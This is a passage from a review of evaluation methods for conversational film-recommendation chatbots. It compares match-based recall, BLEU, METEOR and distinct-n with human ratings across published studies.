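Films may be an unusually easy case. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports how often language models recommended something outside the catalogue:

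| Dataset | Share of recommendations outside the catalogue |
|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.6–2.7% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 11.6–38.7% |
| Amazon Toys | 49.3–61.0% |

The measured rate also varied about tenfold between string-matching programs run on the same output. A paper that reports such a rate should therefore describe how titles were matched and ideally include a hand check of a sample.

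How researchers treat unmatched titles also affects the main score. When He et al. deleted them from the list, so that later titles moved up, GPT-4's Recall@1 on ReDial rose from 4.3 to 4.6 percent. Deleting them is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows suitable films in the catalogue, but it hides mistakes that a real user would see.

Kapetanovic and colleagues give unmatched titles no credit. When they supply a list of candidates, they also give no credit for a film outside that list, even if the human recommended it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.150 under this rule and almost twice that without a list. Using EASE to select the 250 candidates raised its score to 0.228, because that list contained 49 percent of the right films instead of 29 percent.

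*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) describes another approach, which prevents the model from writing titles that aren't in the catalogue. The method stores all catalogue titles as branching sequences of tokens. Once the model writes a marker that opens a title, the program allows only tokens that continue a real one, and the model can close the title only when it is complete. This guarantees only that a recommended film is in the catalogue, so the model can still repeat a film or recommend an unsuitable one.

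### When errors average out

Researchers can defend using a single reference item by arguing that they want to compare systems, not grade individual replies. A good system will be lucky on some turns and unlucky on others, but this should mostly average out over a test set as large as ReDial's, which has 4,198 turns with a recommendation.

Match rates can still rank systems correctly if a suitable recommendation is equally likely to match the recorded choice whichever system makes it. Suppose every turn has 20 equally suitable films, people choose evenly among them, and system A names a suitable film 80 percent of the time and system B 60 percent. Their expected match rates are 4 and 3 percent. Both rates greatly understate how often the systems name a suitable film, but they put the systems in the right order. Over 4,198 turns, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage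 points (treating the two systems' errors as independent), so a one-point gap would usually be detectable. Xu and colleagues had only 161 test cases for INSPIRED, which raises the standard error to about two points and makes the order close to a guess.

Many published gaps are smaller than one point. When Kostric and Balog reran seven systems, over half had Recall@1 scores that differed from the published ones by more than 10 percent, while Recall@10 and Recall@50 were very similar. For a system with a Recall@1 of 4 percent, a 10 percent change is only about 17 turns.

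Results from Xu and colleagues give the defence some support. The researchers had GPT-4 rate how well each recommended film suited the conversation, from 0 to 4, regardless of what the human had recommended. Their tables cover six systems: three recommenders, each with and without extra training data. On ReDial, the Spearman correlation between Recall@1 and the average rating of the first film is 0.89. On INSPIRED, which is much smaller, it is 0.43. Plain Llama 2 ranks third there on Recall@1 but last on the ratings. These correlations are rough because they are based on only six related systems, but they fit the idea that a large test set removes much of the noise.

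If scoring errors favour one kind of system, testing on more turns only makes researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. In the earlier example with one well-known film, a system that chose evenly among all 20 suitable films matched 5 percent of the time. A system that named the well-known film half the time and something unsuitable the other half would match 12 percent of the time, so it would rank higher even though half its recommendations were unsuitable.

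Chatbots that ask questions are at a similar disadvantage. When a user in ReDial says they like comedies, the recorded recommender immediately names two, while ChatGPT asks about a favourite comedy or actor. This is sensible but scores zero because the recording contains no answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues sampled 100 of ChatGPT's failures and found that 36 were clarifying questions. When a user simulator could answer its questions, ChatGPT's Recall@10 rose from 17 to 57 percent. The simulator knew which film the human had recommended, so its hints explain part of the rise.

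Xu and colleagues found a more direct conflict when they varied how closely BARCOR's training followed the recorded choices. Up to a point, following them less closely improved results with a user simulator but lowered scores on the recordings. They attribute this to differences in the information users give. People in ReDial mention many films but describe their taste only briefly, so it helps to know which films tend to occur together. The simulator mentions fewer films and describes preferences in more detail, which favours systems that match descriptions. A team that tuned its chatbot on ReDial alone would choose the setting that does worse with users who describe their preferences more fully.

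### Accepting more than one item

Recall@10 and Recall@50 reduce this problem by scoring longer lists. If 20 films are equally suitable, a list of ten of them will include the human's choice half the time, compared with 5 percent for a single film. Bernard and Balog suspect that papers use such large values of k because smaller ones are too insensitive when only one answer counts as right. But a chatbot that listed 50 titles would be useless, so these scores are weak evidence about the one or two films in a reply.

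A better solution would be to list all the acceptable films for each turn and count any of them as correct. The expected score would then be the probability that the system names an acceptable film. A perfect system would score 100 percent whether it always named the most famous acceptable film or varied its choice.

Xu and colleagues show how to build such sets, although they used theirs only for training. For each conversation, they retrieved the 50 films whose descriptions were most similar to it. A language model trained on GPT-4's judgements then rated each film from 0 to 4, and they kept those rated above 3.5. This increased the number of conversation-film pairs in ReDial's training data from 29,810 to 377,313.

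If those films are suitable, a typical test turn leaves out a dozen good answers. But the sets probably contain mistakes. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on 625 examples, which is good but far from perfect. Training BARCOR only on the new sets also reduced its Recall@10 from 17.3 to 12.6 percent. Either the sets include films that people wouldn't recommend, or the model learned to name good films that the human hadn't chosen. Exact matching can't distinguish these explanations, so people would have to check the sets before using them as a test.

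Another option is to give partial credit for films similar to the human's choice. In the *Nightmare on Elm Street* conversation, *Halloween* might then get 0.8 and *Coco* 0.1, where exact matching gives both zero. But a film can be similar to the reference item without suiting the user. If the human recommends the 2017 version of *It* because the user has already seen the 1990 one, the older version is very similar but a bad recommendation. Rating each film against the conversation, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4, avoids this mistake as long as the ratings account for what the user has already seen.

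Neither method stops a chatbot from recommending the same few popular items whenever they are acceptable. To detect this, researchers can report how much of the catalogue a system recommends, as Kapetanovic and colleagues do, and calculate recall separately for rare films, as Xu and colleagues did for films with fewer than four mentions. For those films, BARCOR's top-ten recall was 2.1 percent after training with the new sets, compared with 1.2 percent when its own recommender had selected the extra films.

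## Do the scores follow human ratings in dialogue generally?

Most studies comparing automatic scores with human ratings use general chat or sentences about restaurants, and most cover BLEU and similar measures of overlap. None of the studies below includes entity F1.

### Twitter and technical chat

Many later studies cite a test by Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They took conversations from Twitter and from chat rooms where people help each other with Ubuntu, an operating system. They picked 20 conversations from each dataset and collected five possible next replies to each conversation. One was a random reply from elsewhere in the test set, and a person wrote another. Two programs each chose one from existing human replies, and a neural network generated the last.

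Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each of the 100 replies per dataset was, from 1 to 5. The researchers left out two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

| Measure | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
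| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

METEOR is another measure from translation. It accepts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, as well as exact words, and it weights recall more heavily than precision.

None of the Ubuntu correlations is statistically significant. When the researchers randomly split the raters in half, the two halves' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets, so disagreement among raters can't explain the weak results.

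If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 means that BLEU-2 gives the better of two random replies the higher score about 62 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.04, it does so 51 percent of the time.

BLEU-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings on Twitter is surprisingly close to BLEU-2's, given that only four replies had a BLEU-4 above a billionth. The rest had practically no matching 4-grams, so smoothing gave them tiny scores. Those scores still reflect matches in single words and word pairs, and their differences count towards the Spearman correlation because it uses only rank order. But the differences are too small to help the Pearson correlation, which drops from 0.39 for BLEU-2 to 0.14 for BLEU-4. Liu, Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend BLEU-2 to anyone who wants to use BLEU on dialogue.

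Much of BLEU-2's agreement with the raters came from punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Without them, its Spearman correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Removing them also leaves fewer word pairs to match, which may explain part of the drop.

Twitter replies close in length to the reference reply scored higher on BLEU-2, but raters did not clearly prefer them. About half the replies were within roughly six words of the reference's length. Their average BLEU-2 was 0.074, against 0.042 for the others. Their average human rating was 2.66, against 2.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

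The scores and human ratings differed in two conversations. In one, a user had just learned how many people a stadium holds. Raters liked the reply "makes sense. thanks!", but it got a low score because the reference reply expressed the same thanks in other words. In the other, a user who had never felt sadder got the reply "i'm just so happy for you", which had a high BLEU-1 score but low ratings.

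The study is small, with only 100 replies. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.52 for the Twitter correlation of 0.36, and about −0.16 to 0.23 for the Ubuntu correlation of 0.04. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each group of five replies shares a conversation. Each conversation also had only one reference reply. The volunteers rated only appropriateness, so the results don't show whether BLEU follows human ratings of fluency or informativeness.

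However, the mix of replies should have raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings. It included random replies as well as ones written for the conversation, and correlations are usually higher when quality varies widely. The chatbots compared in a paper tend to be much closer in quality.

### When the system is told what to say

In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) expected overlap measures to do better in narrow tasks. Their systems turn a short code for the content, such as "inform (food = Chinese)", into a sentence like "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." As in translation, the content is fixed, so any correct sentence will probably share words with the reference.

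The study used two restaurant datasets: DSTC2, which has one reference sentence for each code, and Restaurants, which has two. For 20 codes from each dataset, people rated five sentences per code: the reference and the output of four systems. Of the 18 raters, the study kept the 11 who agreed best with one another.

| Measure | DSTC2, Spearman | DSTC2, Pearson | Restaurants, Spearman | Restaurants, Pearson |
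|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | −0.32 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.32 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap measures follow human ratings more closely in narrow tasks. This is true of METEOR, which followed the ratings more closely in these tasks than on Twitter or Ubuntu. The evidence for BLEU is much less clear, because its Spearman correlation with the ratings is negative on DSTC2 and not significant on Restaurants.

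The Pearson and Spearman correlations can have opposite signs because most sentences got the top rating. A few bad sentences with low scores are enough to make the Pearson correlation positive, while the Spearman correlation depends more on the order of the many nearly perfect sentences. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative values to DSTC2's single reference, but that can't be the whole explanation because METEOR's correlation was positive with the same reference.

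The test also favored the measures, because one in every five rated sentences was the reference itself, which gets a perfect score by definition. The published p-values fit a sample of 100, so the correlations seem to include these reference sentences.

Wording varies so little in these datasets that a program reached a BLEU-4 of 0.81 on DSTC2 by picking any stored sentence of the right type. The best recommendation chatbot in the COLA paper had a BLEU-2 of only 0.026 on ReDial.

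A larger study found only weak correlations with human ratings, even on a narrow task. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 measures on 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The best word-based measure had a Spearman correlation with informativeness of between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the system and dataset.

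The measures followed human ratings more closely for bad sentences. Among sentences rated low for informativeness, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, but among average and good ones they barely reached 0.2. One system produced "i but i but i but", which had low human ratings and low scores on the measures. Another produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", which the raters gave 6 out of 6. Its average score on the overlap measures was 1.4 on the same scale, because the reference was "the donatello has internet".

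No more than 7 percent of the ratings were low, which helps explain the weak overall correlations. This also supports using BLEU mainly to detect broken output.

### Telling systems apart without agreeing with users

Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, tested separately whether measures agree with users and whether they can distinguish systems. For the first test, they took pairs of answers from a Microsoft support forum, where users can vote for helpful answers. A measure was right if it gave the higher score to the answer with more votes. For the second, they ran 23 systems on 1,000 conversations from the forum and counted how many of the 253 pairs of systems had significantly different scores.

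| Measure | Agreement with users' votes | Pairs of systems told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | – |
| BLEU-2 | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| METEOR | 55.7% | 65.6% |
| BERTScore | 56.8% | 60.5% |
| BERT-RUBER | 73.0% | 36.4% |

BERT-RUBER, a model trained on similar conversations to predict whether an answer fits the question, agreed best with users' votes but was the worst at distinguishing between systems. METEOR scores differed significantly for almost two thirds of the pairs of systems, but they matched users' votes only slightly more often than guessing would.

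A statistically significant difference in score is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sample, but users may not care about it. In the 2016 study, too, systems' scores on measures based on word meanings differed significantly on the Ubuntu data, although those measures did not correlate significantly with human ratings there.

Liu, Zhou and Wilson consider METEOR the best existing measure overall for single answers, but its lead over BLEU in predicting votes is only 1.5 to 3.6 points. Part of their evidence comes from a third test that uses BLEU-2 in place of human ratings of whether an answer has the right content. They chose BLEU-2 because it had done best in the 2016 study, where its correlation was at most 0.39.

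On a second dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, METEOR was right 94 percent of the time and BLEU about 91 percent. The researchers warn that these figures are inflated, because the test was to pick out the Wikipedia sentences on which human writers had based the reference answers.

### Averages can work when single scores don't

Suppose a reply scores 1 if it shares a pair of neighbouring words with the reference reply, and 0 otherwise. Suitable replies do so 20 percent of the time and unsuitable ones 10 percent. Three chatbots differ only in how often their replies are suitable:

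| Chatbot | Suitable replies | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| B | 60% | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16 |
| C | 40% | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 |

The correlation between suitability and score is only 0.13 across individual replies, because most suitable replies score 0, but it is 1 across the three chatbots' expected averages.

As with match rates for films, this takes plenty of replies and a reasonably large gap. With 4,000 replies from each chatbot, A would score higher than B about 99 percent of the time, but with 100 it would do so only about 65 percent of the time. A chatbot with 62 percent suitable replies would beat B only about 60 percent of the time, even with 4,000 replies each. (These figures treat all replies as independent.)

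Averaging also can't correct for differences in style. Suppose 90 percent of chatbot D's replies are suitable, but it words them in its own way, so its suitable replies share a word pair with the reference only 12 percent of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.118, which puts the best chatbot last. Adding D to the other three changes the system-level correlation from 1 to −0.08.

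*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) covers programs that write comments for software code. Six large language models scored below three older models on BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap measure) and METEOR, but above them on a measure that compares the meaning of sentences. This is presumably because the older models had learned the style of the reference comments. A chatbot trained on ReDial could have the same advantage over a general language model.

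The system-level evidence is encouraging but limited. Novikova and colleagues compared two systems on each of three datasets, and the system with more overlap always had the higher average rating for informativeness. An unrelated measure would give the same result by chance one time in eight. For overall quality, the order by overlap matched the order by rating on only one dataset, where the two ratings differed by 0.01.

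*CUS-QA* (2025), a test of factual question answering, reports system-level correlations above 0.85 between BLEU and human ratings of correctness for questions about text. Many of the answers are names, which may explain why simple overlap worked well. When answers were scored individually, measures that use a language model did best, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike a request for a film, though, a factual question usually has one right answer.

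### Replies by newer language models

Overlap measures can detect broken sentences, which early dialogue systems often produced but newer language models rarely do. *RECOM* (2026) compares five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions from Reddit with several reference answers each. BLEU and ROUGE reliably gave a model's answers higher scores than answers paired with the wrong question. But BLEU-1 for the five models ranged only from 21.1 to 22.6 out of 100. The models may be about equally good, so the narrow range alone doesn't prove that BLEU-1 failed to detect differences in quality. However, their order changed from one overlap measure to another, so a ranking based on a single measure deserves little trust.

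Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, studied chatbots that play a character with a given background. BLEU's average Pearson correlation was 0.15 with one human rater and 0.02 with the other. The raters' correlation with each other was 0.44, and two LLM judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 with the raters. The test covered only 20 dialogues, one of the raters was an author of the paper, and the replies came from fine-tuned versions of T5, an older language model. BLEU can also miss a change in meaning. In an example Zhang and Traum invented, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and a reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" gets a BLEU of 89 out of 100.

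The extra text that language models often add can also lower the score of a good answer. In *BALSAM* (2025), which tests models on Arabic, BLEU and ROUGE had low average correlations with human ratings, though the correlations varied widely between tasks. They generally rose when a language model extracted the answer from the output before scoring.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) provides the best evidence for BLEU. It uses BLEU to score answers to users' instructions against references written by strong language models. The scores matched people's preferences nearly as well as those of leading reward models, which are trained to predict such preferences. More references helped, as in the DailyDialog study by Gupta and colleagues, and references from stronger models helped most. Poor references may therefore explain some of BLEU's bad results in dialogue. Answers to instructions also tend to be much longer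 than ReDial's messages of seven or eight words, so there is more text to compare.

### Distinct-n and human ratings of variety

Ratings of quality are a poor test of distinct-n. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that people who rate texts for quality don't notice if a system copies sentences from its training data. A rater who sees one good reply also can't know that the chatbot sends it to everyone, so researchers have to show raters several replies together and ask about variety.

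Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated variety of wording from variety of content. They first had language models write sets of ten texts at different temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often.

For the second test, crowdworkers wrote five replies to the same message, making the content of the replies as different as possible. They then picked one reply and rephrased it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". A set with similar content includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The table shows Spearman correlations with temperature and with the kind of set.

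| Type of text | Temperature: distinct-n | Temperature: raters | Content: distinct-n | Content: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Completions of three-word prompts | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature than the human ratings did, but it was much worse at detecting varied content. The raters' correlation of 0.85 for story endings is close to the maximum of about 0.87 possible with only two kinds of set. A measure based on sentence meanings came closer to the raters, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.77.

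These results concern several replies to one message, while chatbot papers pool single replies to different messages. The distinction between varied wording and varied content still matters there, since "You should watch *Halloween*", "*Halloween* is worth seeing" and "Give *Halloween* a try" are worded differently but make the same recommendation.

Raters need careful instructions as well. In pilot tests, raters gave varied sets of texts low marks for diversity if the texts were bad, so Tevet and Berant told them to ignore quality. In their test of distinct-1, Liu, Sabour and colleagues dropped raters whose scores differed too much from the average. Dropping them makes the remaining ratings more consistent but may remove legitimate disagreement.

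Language models may be able to do some of this rating. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that a model's judgements of diversity matched those of expert annotators 80.6 percent of the time.

### How much to read into a weak correlation

A weak reply-level correlation is a good reason not to use a score on single replies, for instance to choose the better of two or to filter training data. The measure may still rank systems correctly, since averaging over many replies can remove much of the error. To check this, researchers need human ratings for a good number of systems, including ones of different kinds.

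Correlations from different studies are also hard to compare. METEOR's correlation was 0.35 on Restaurants and BLEU-2's was 0.36 on Twitter, but the two halves of the raters agreed at 0.65 on Restaurants and 0.95 on Twitter. METEOR was therefore closer to the best result anyone could expect. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such studies, finds that they differ in their tasks, the type of correlation they use, and the number and quality of their human ratings. Many report no correlation, or results that contradict one another.

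Liu, Lowe and colleagues got very different results from Twitter and Ubuntu with the same procedure, so we cannot assume that BLEU's 0.36 carries over to film recommendations. They advise against using a measure on a new task until someone has compared it with human ratings on that task.

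## Do the scores follow human ratings of recommendation chatbots?

Most of the evidence on recommendation chatbots comes from papers that present a new system and report automatic scores and human ratings for it and its rivals. These comparisons are small, and each team has an interest in its own system doing well. In *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning*, Manzoor and Jannach (2021) instead tested two chatbots that other teams had built.

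### Replies copied from the training data

Manzoor and Jannach tested two chatbots, KBRD and the 2018 system released with ReDial, which they call DeepCRS. They randomly selected 70 ReDial dialogues and had both chatbots reply to the users' messages. DeepCRS produced 399 replies and KBRD 359, because KBRD sometimes returned nothing.

Two judges per system then marked each reply as meaningful or not at that point in the dialogue. All were doctoral students in computer science, and one was an author of the paper. They got no definition of "meaningful" but agreed on 93 percent of DeepCRS's replies and 96 percent of KBRD's.

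| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Replies judged not meaningful | 31% | 42% |
| Small talk judged meaningful | 85% | 87% |
| Recommendations judged meaningful | 60% | 55% |
| Dialogues without any problem | 5 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Different sentences used | 46 | 159 |
| New sentences | 0 | 5 |
| Broken sentences | 0 | 11 |

Many of the bad recommendations were easy to agree on. For example, one system suggested *The Secret Life of Pets*, an animated comedy, to someone who liked *Avengers: Infinity War*.

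The judges preferred DeepCRS, although KBRD has a much higher distinct-n score (0.45 against 0.13 for 4-grams in the KBRD paper). DeepCRS made more small talk, which the judges usually accepted, but this explains little of its lead. Excluding small talk, about 62 percent of DeepCRS's replies were meaningful, compared with 49 percent of KBRD's.

Nearly all the sentences from DeepCRS and KBRD came from the training data. DeepCRS used 44 sentences word for word and two with the words in a different order. KBRD copied 87 exactly and reordered another 59. Manzoor and Jannach question using linguistic measures on such systems, since the measures mostly score sentences that crowdworkers wrote.

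This is a strong objection to treating the scores as evidence of good writing. Distinct-n reflects a real difference between the systems, because KBRD picks from a much larger stock of sentences, but it can't measure whether KBRD picks the right sentence.

### A few dozen rules beat both systems

Manzoor and Jannach also wrote a simple chatbot made of a few dozen if-statements. It looks for keywords to guess what the user wants, then picks one of a few stock sentences taken from ReDial. If the user wants a recommendation, it inserts a film of the requested genre or one similar to the film the user mentioned last. It recommends only films in the top 15 percent by popularity. It can't really answer questions, so it replies with something encouraging, such as "Yes, you should try it out", or admits that it doesn't know.

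The researchers recruited 137 people to rate replies from all three systems on a scale from 1 (entirely meaningless) to 5 (perfectly meaningful). About half failed an attention check, and the researchers removed another 11 for suspicious ratings, such as very different scores for "Hi" and "Hi there". The remaining 58 participants rated replies at 522 points in a new sample of 70 dialogues. The rule-based system averaged 3.77, KBRD 3.52 and DeepCRS 3.07.

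The paper doesn't report BLEU or distinct-n for the rule-based system. The system had so few stock sentences that its wording was probably repetitive apart from the film titles, but participants who saw one reply at a time couldn't have noticed.

These participants preferred KBRD to DeepCRS, as distinct-n would predict and contrary to the student judges. Two other teams have also had people rate both systems:

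| Raters | What they rated | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 annotators, KBRD paper (2019) | Consistency with the dialogue, 1–3 | 1.73 | 1.99 |
| 2 student judges per system (2021) | Meaningful or not | 69% | 58% |
| 58 participants (2021) | Meaningfulness, 1–5 | 3.07 | 3.52 |
| 2 crowdworkers, time-aware model paper (2022) | Informativeness, 0–2 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

KBRD comes out ahead in three of the four tests. The student judges may have differed because they read whole dialogues with all of a system's replies filled in and marked repeated recommendations as bad. The 58 participants saw only the human conversation up to one point and a single reply from each system, so they couldn't tell whether a system repeated its recommendations.

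KBRD repeated itself more than DeepCRS within a conversation. In the dialogues used with the 58 participants, Manzoor and Jannach found 32 repeated recommendations and 14 repeated sentences from KBRD, compared with 19 and 4 from DeepCRS. KBRD also produced 17 broken replies, while DeepCRS produced none.

Distinct-n pools replies from all conversations, so it can't distinguish repetition within a conversation from repetition across conversations. A stock sentence that appears once in each of 100 conversations lowers the score a good deal, though no user sees it twice. If a chatbot recommends *Halloween* twice to the same person, that person will notice, but the score will barely change.

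Other explanations are possible. The two groups rated different dialogues, and only one judge rated both systems in the student test. The student judges also saw the human recommender's reply next to the chatbot's and may have judged the chatbot's reply against it, although Manzoor and Jannach consider this risk modest.

### Five systems and two raters

Wang and colleagues published automatic scores and human ratings for five systems in their paper on the time-aware model. The five are the versions with ordinary and diverse beam search and three older systems. The same two crowdworkers rated all five systems and the human recommenders' replies from 0 to 2. The automatic scores are in percent.

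| System | Distinct-2 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | Fluency | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCRS | 22.5 | 17.8 | 7.4 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| KBRD | 26.3 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| KGSF | 28.9 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Time-aware model, ordinary beam search | 35.8 | 19.1 | 9.3 | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| Time-aware model, diverse beam search | 45.7 | 19.1 | 8.9 | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
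| Human recommenders | – | – | – | 1.95 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

KGSF has a higher distinct-2 than DeepCRS and KBRD, but the raters found it clearly the least informative and least coherent of the five systems. The systems' order by BLEU-2 is the same as the raters' order for informativeness, with KGSF last, except that the top two tie. The three older systems have the same BLEU-4 score.

The Spearman correlation with informativeness is 0.97 for BLEU-2, 0.78 for BLEU-4 and 0.70 for distinct-2. The five systems' average fluency ratings are nearly the same, between 1.91 and 1.95, and fluency's correlation with distinct-2 is zero.

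With five systems, even a correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence, because an unrelated measure would score at least that high in 14 of the 120 possible orders, or about 12 percent of the time. The result for distinct-2 also depends on the two versions of the time-aware model, which lead on almost everything. Among the three older systems, the correlation between distinct-2 and informativeness is −0.5.

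The comparison is probably also unfair to distinct-n. Wang and colleagues probably copied KGSF's distinct scores from an earlier paper, so the scores may come from different replies than the ones the crowdworkers read. BLEU is less likely to have this problem, because Wang and colleagues probably calculated it only where they had the replies. They describe it as an addition to the measures in earlier work, and they leave it blank for two systems whose distinct scores they report.

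The paper's sample conversation with a horror fan doesn't explain KGSF's low ratings either, since KGSF suggests two films, *The Descent* and *Insidious*, while KBRD recommends *Halloween* twice.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two newer papers give BLEU, distinct-n and human ratings for eight systems each. In the HGCRS paper, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt all eight on the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Three raters scored 100 replies per system on each of two datasets, without knowing which system produced each reply.

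The ratings in *LumiCRS* are harder to interpret. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo grading 1,000 replies and three experts grading 200 of them, but later refers to "crowd annotators". It also doesn't state which dataset the ratings cover, so the table below uses its automatic scores for ReDial.

The table gives Spearman correlations with informativeness, calculated from the published averages. The BLEU column uses BLEU-2 in the first two rows and BLEU-4 in the others. The last column adds Recall@1 for comparison.

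| New system in the paper | Dataset | Systems | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware model (2022) | ReDial | 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LumiCRS (2025) | ReDial | 8 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| HGCRS (2026) | ReDial | 8 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| HGCRS (2026) | INSPIRED | 8 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

BLEU follows the human ratings closely in the first two comparisons and hardly at all in the others. Most of the difference comes from KGSF. In the HGCRS paper, KGSF has the highest BLEU on both ReDial (26.7, against 12.2 for the runner-up) and INSPIRED, but raters put it last on nearly everything. Without KGSF, BLEU's correlation with rated informativeness rises to 0.54 on ReDial and 0.76 on INSPIRED.

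Raters ranked KGSF last in both the 2022 and the 2026 paper, but its BLEU score was the lowest in one and the highest in the other. Zhang and colleagues see this as a limitation of overlap measures. They also replaced all film titles with one placeholder, which may have contributed, but they don't report BLEU with the titles left in, so the size of the effect is unknown. The rebuilt KGSF may also produce quite different text from the original.

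Distinct-2 correlates positively with human ratings in all four comparisons, but the correlation is only 0.31 on ReDial in the HGCRS paper. STEP, one of the eight systems in that comparison, has the lowest distinct-2 (0.011) but the third-highest rating for informativeness. As in the test of the rule-based system, the raters would hardly have noticed the repetition that lowers distinct-2.

Recall@1 follows human ratings about as well as distinct-2 overall, even though it doesn't measure wording. Raters may find a reply more informative if its film is well chosen. But some systems are also better than others at everything, and then any reasonable measure will match the ratings.

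In the LumiCRS comparison, for example, KBRD, KGSF and VRICR score below the other five systems on BLEU-2, distinct-2, Recall@1 and informativeness, which is enough to produce high correlations. Among those three, the BLEU-2 order is the exact reverse of the raters' order.

Each paper's own system also gets the highest rating for informativeness. When HGCRS is excluded, the ReDial correlations in the HGCRS paper fall to −0.21 for BLEU and 0.14 for distinct-2. The distinct-2 correlations in the LumiCRS and INSPIRED comparisons stay high, at 0.85 and 0.88.

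None of these papers reports entity F1, so they can't show whether it follows human ratings. The closest evidence is still the travel chatbot study by Liao and colleagues, in which raters preferred the system with higher entity accuracy to the one with higher BLEU.

### What raters are asked

Raters can only agree with a measure about something they have been asked to judge, and papers ask about different things:

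| Quality | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the reply is grammatical and easy to understand |
| Informativeness | Whether it contains useful or meaningful information |
| Coherence or consistency | Whether it fits the conversation so far |
| Mode appropriateness | Whether this was a good moment to recommend something or just to chat |
| Meaningfulness | Whether the reply, including any recommendation, makes sense as a whole |

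Even papers that use the same word, such as "informativeness", can define it differently. Wang and colleagues told raters to treat safe replies as uninformative. Distinct-n also penalises safe replies, so this instruction builds in some agreement between the ratings and distinct-n. In *LumiCRS*, a reply gets full marks for informativeness only if its information is comprehensive and in-depth, which favours longer replies. *Where and What* (2026) asks for accurate, sufficient details that fully address the user's request.

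The HGCRS paper introduces mode appropriateness, which lets raters accept a friendly goodbye where the recorded recommender suggested another film, or the other way round.

Manzoor and Jannach point out in *INFACT* that human evaluations mostly concern language and often leave out whether the recommendation suits the user. "Have you seen *Black Panther* (2018)?" is a fluent reply to someone who wants a romantic film, but a poor recommendation. They also criticise papers for using few raters and saying little about them.

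In the original test of DeepCRS, ten judges ranked its replies against those of the human recommender and a basic text generator. Such a ranking can show that DeepCRS beats the text generator, but not that it is good enough to use, so Manzoor and Jannach had judges mark each reply as meaningful or not.

Raters also often disagree with one another. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) measured the reliability of people who rate conversations they didn't take part in. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single rater's reliability was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.12 for how humanlike the chatbot was. Combining several people's ratings raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41.

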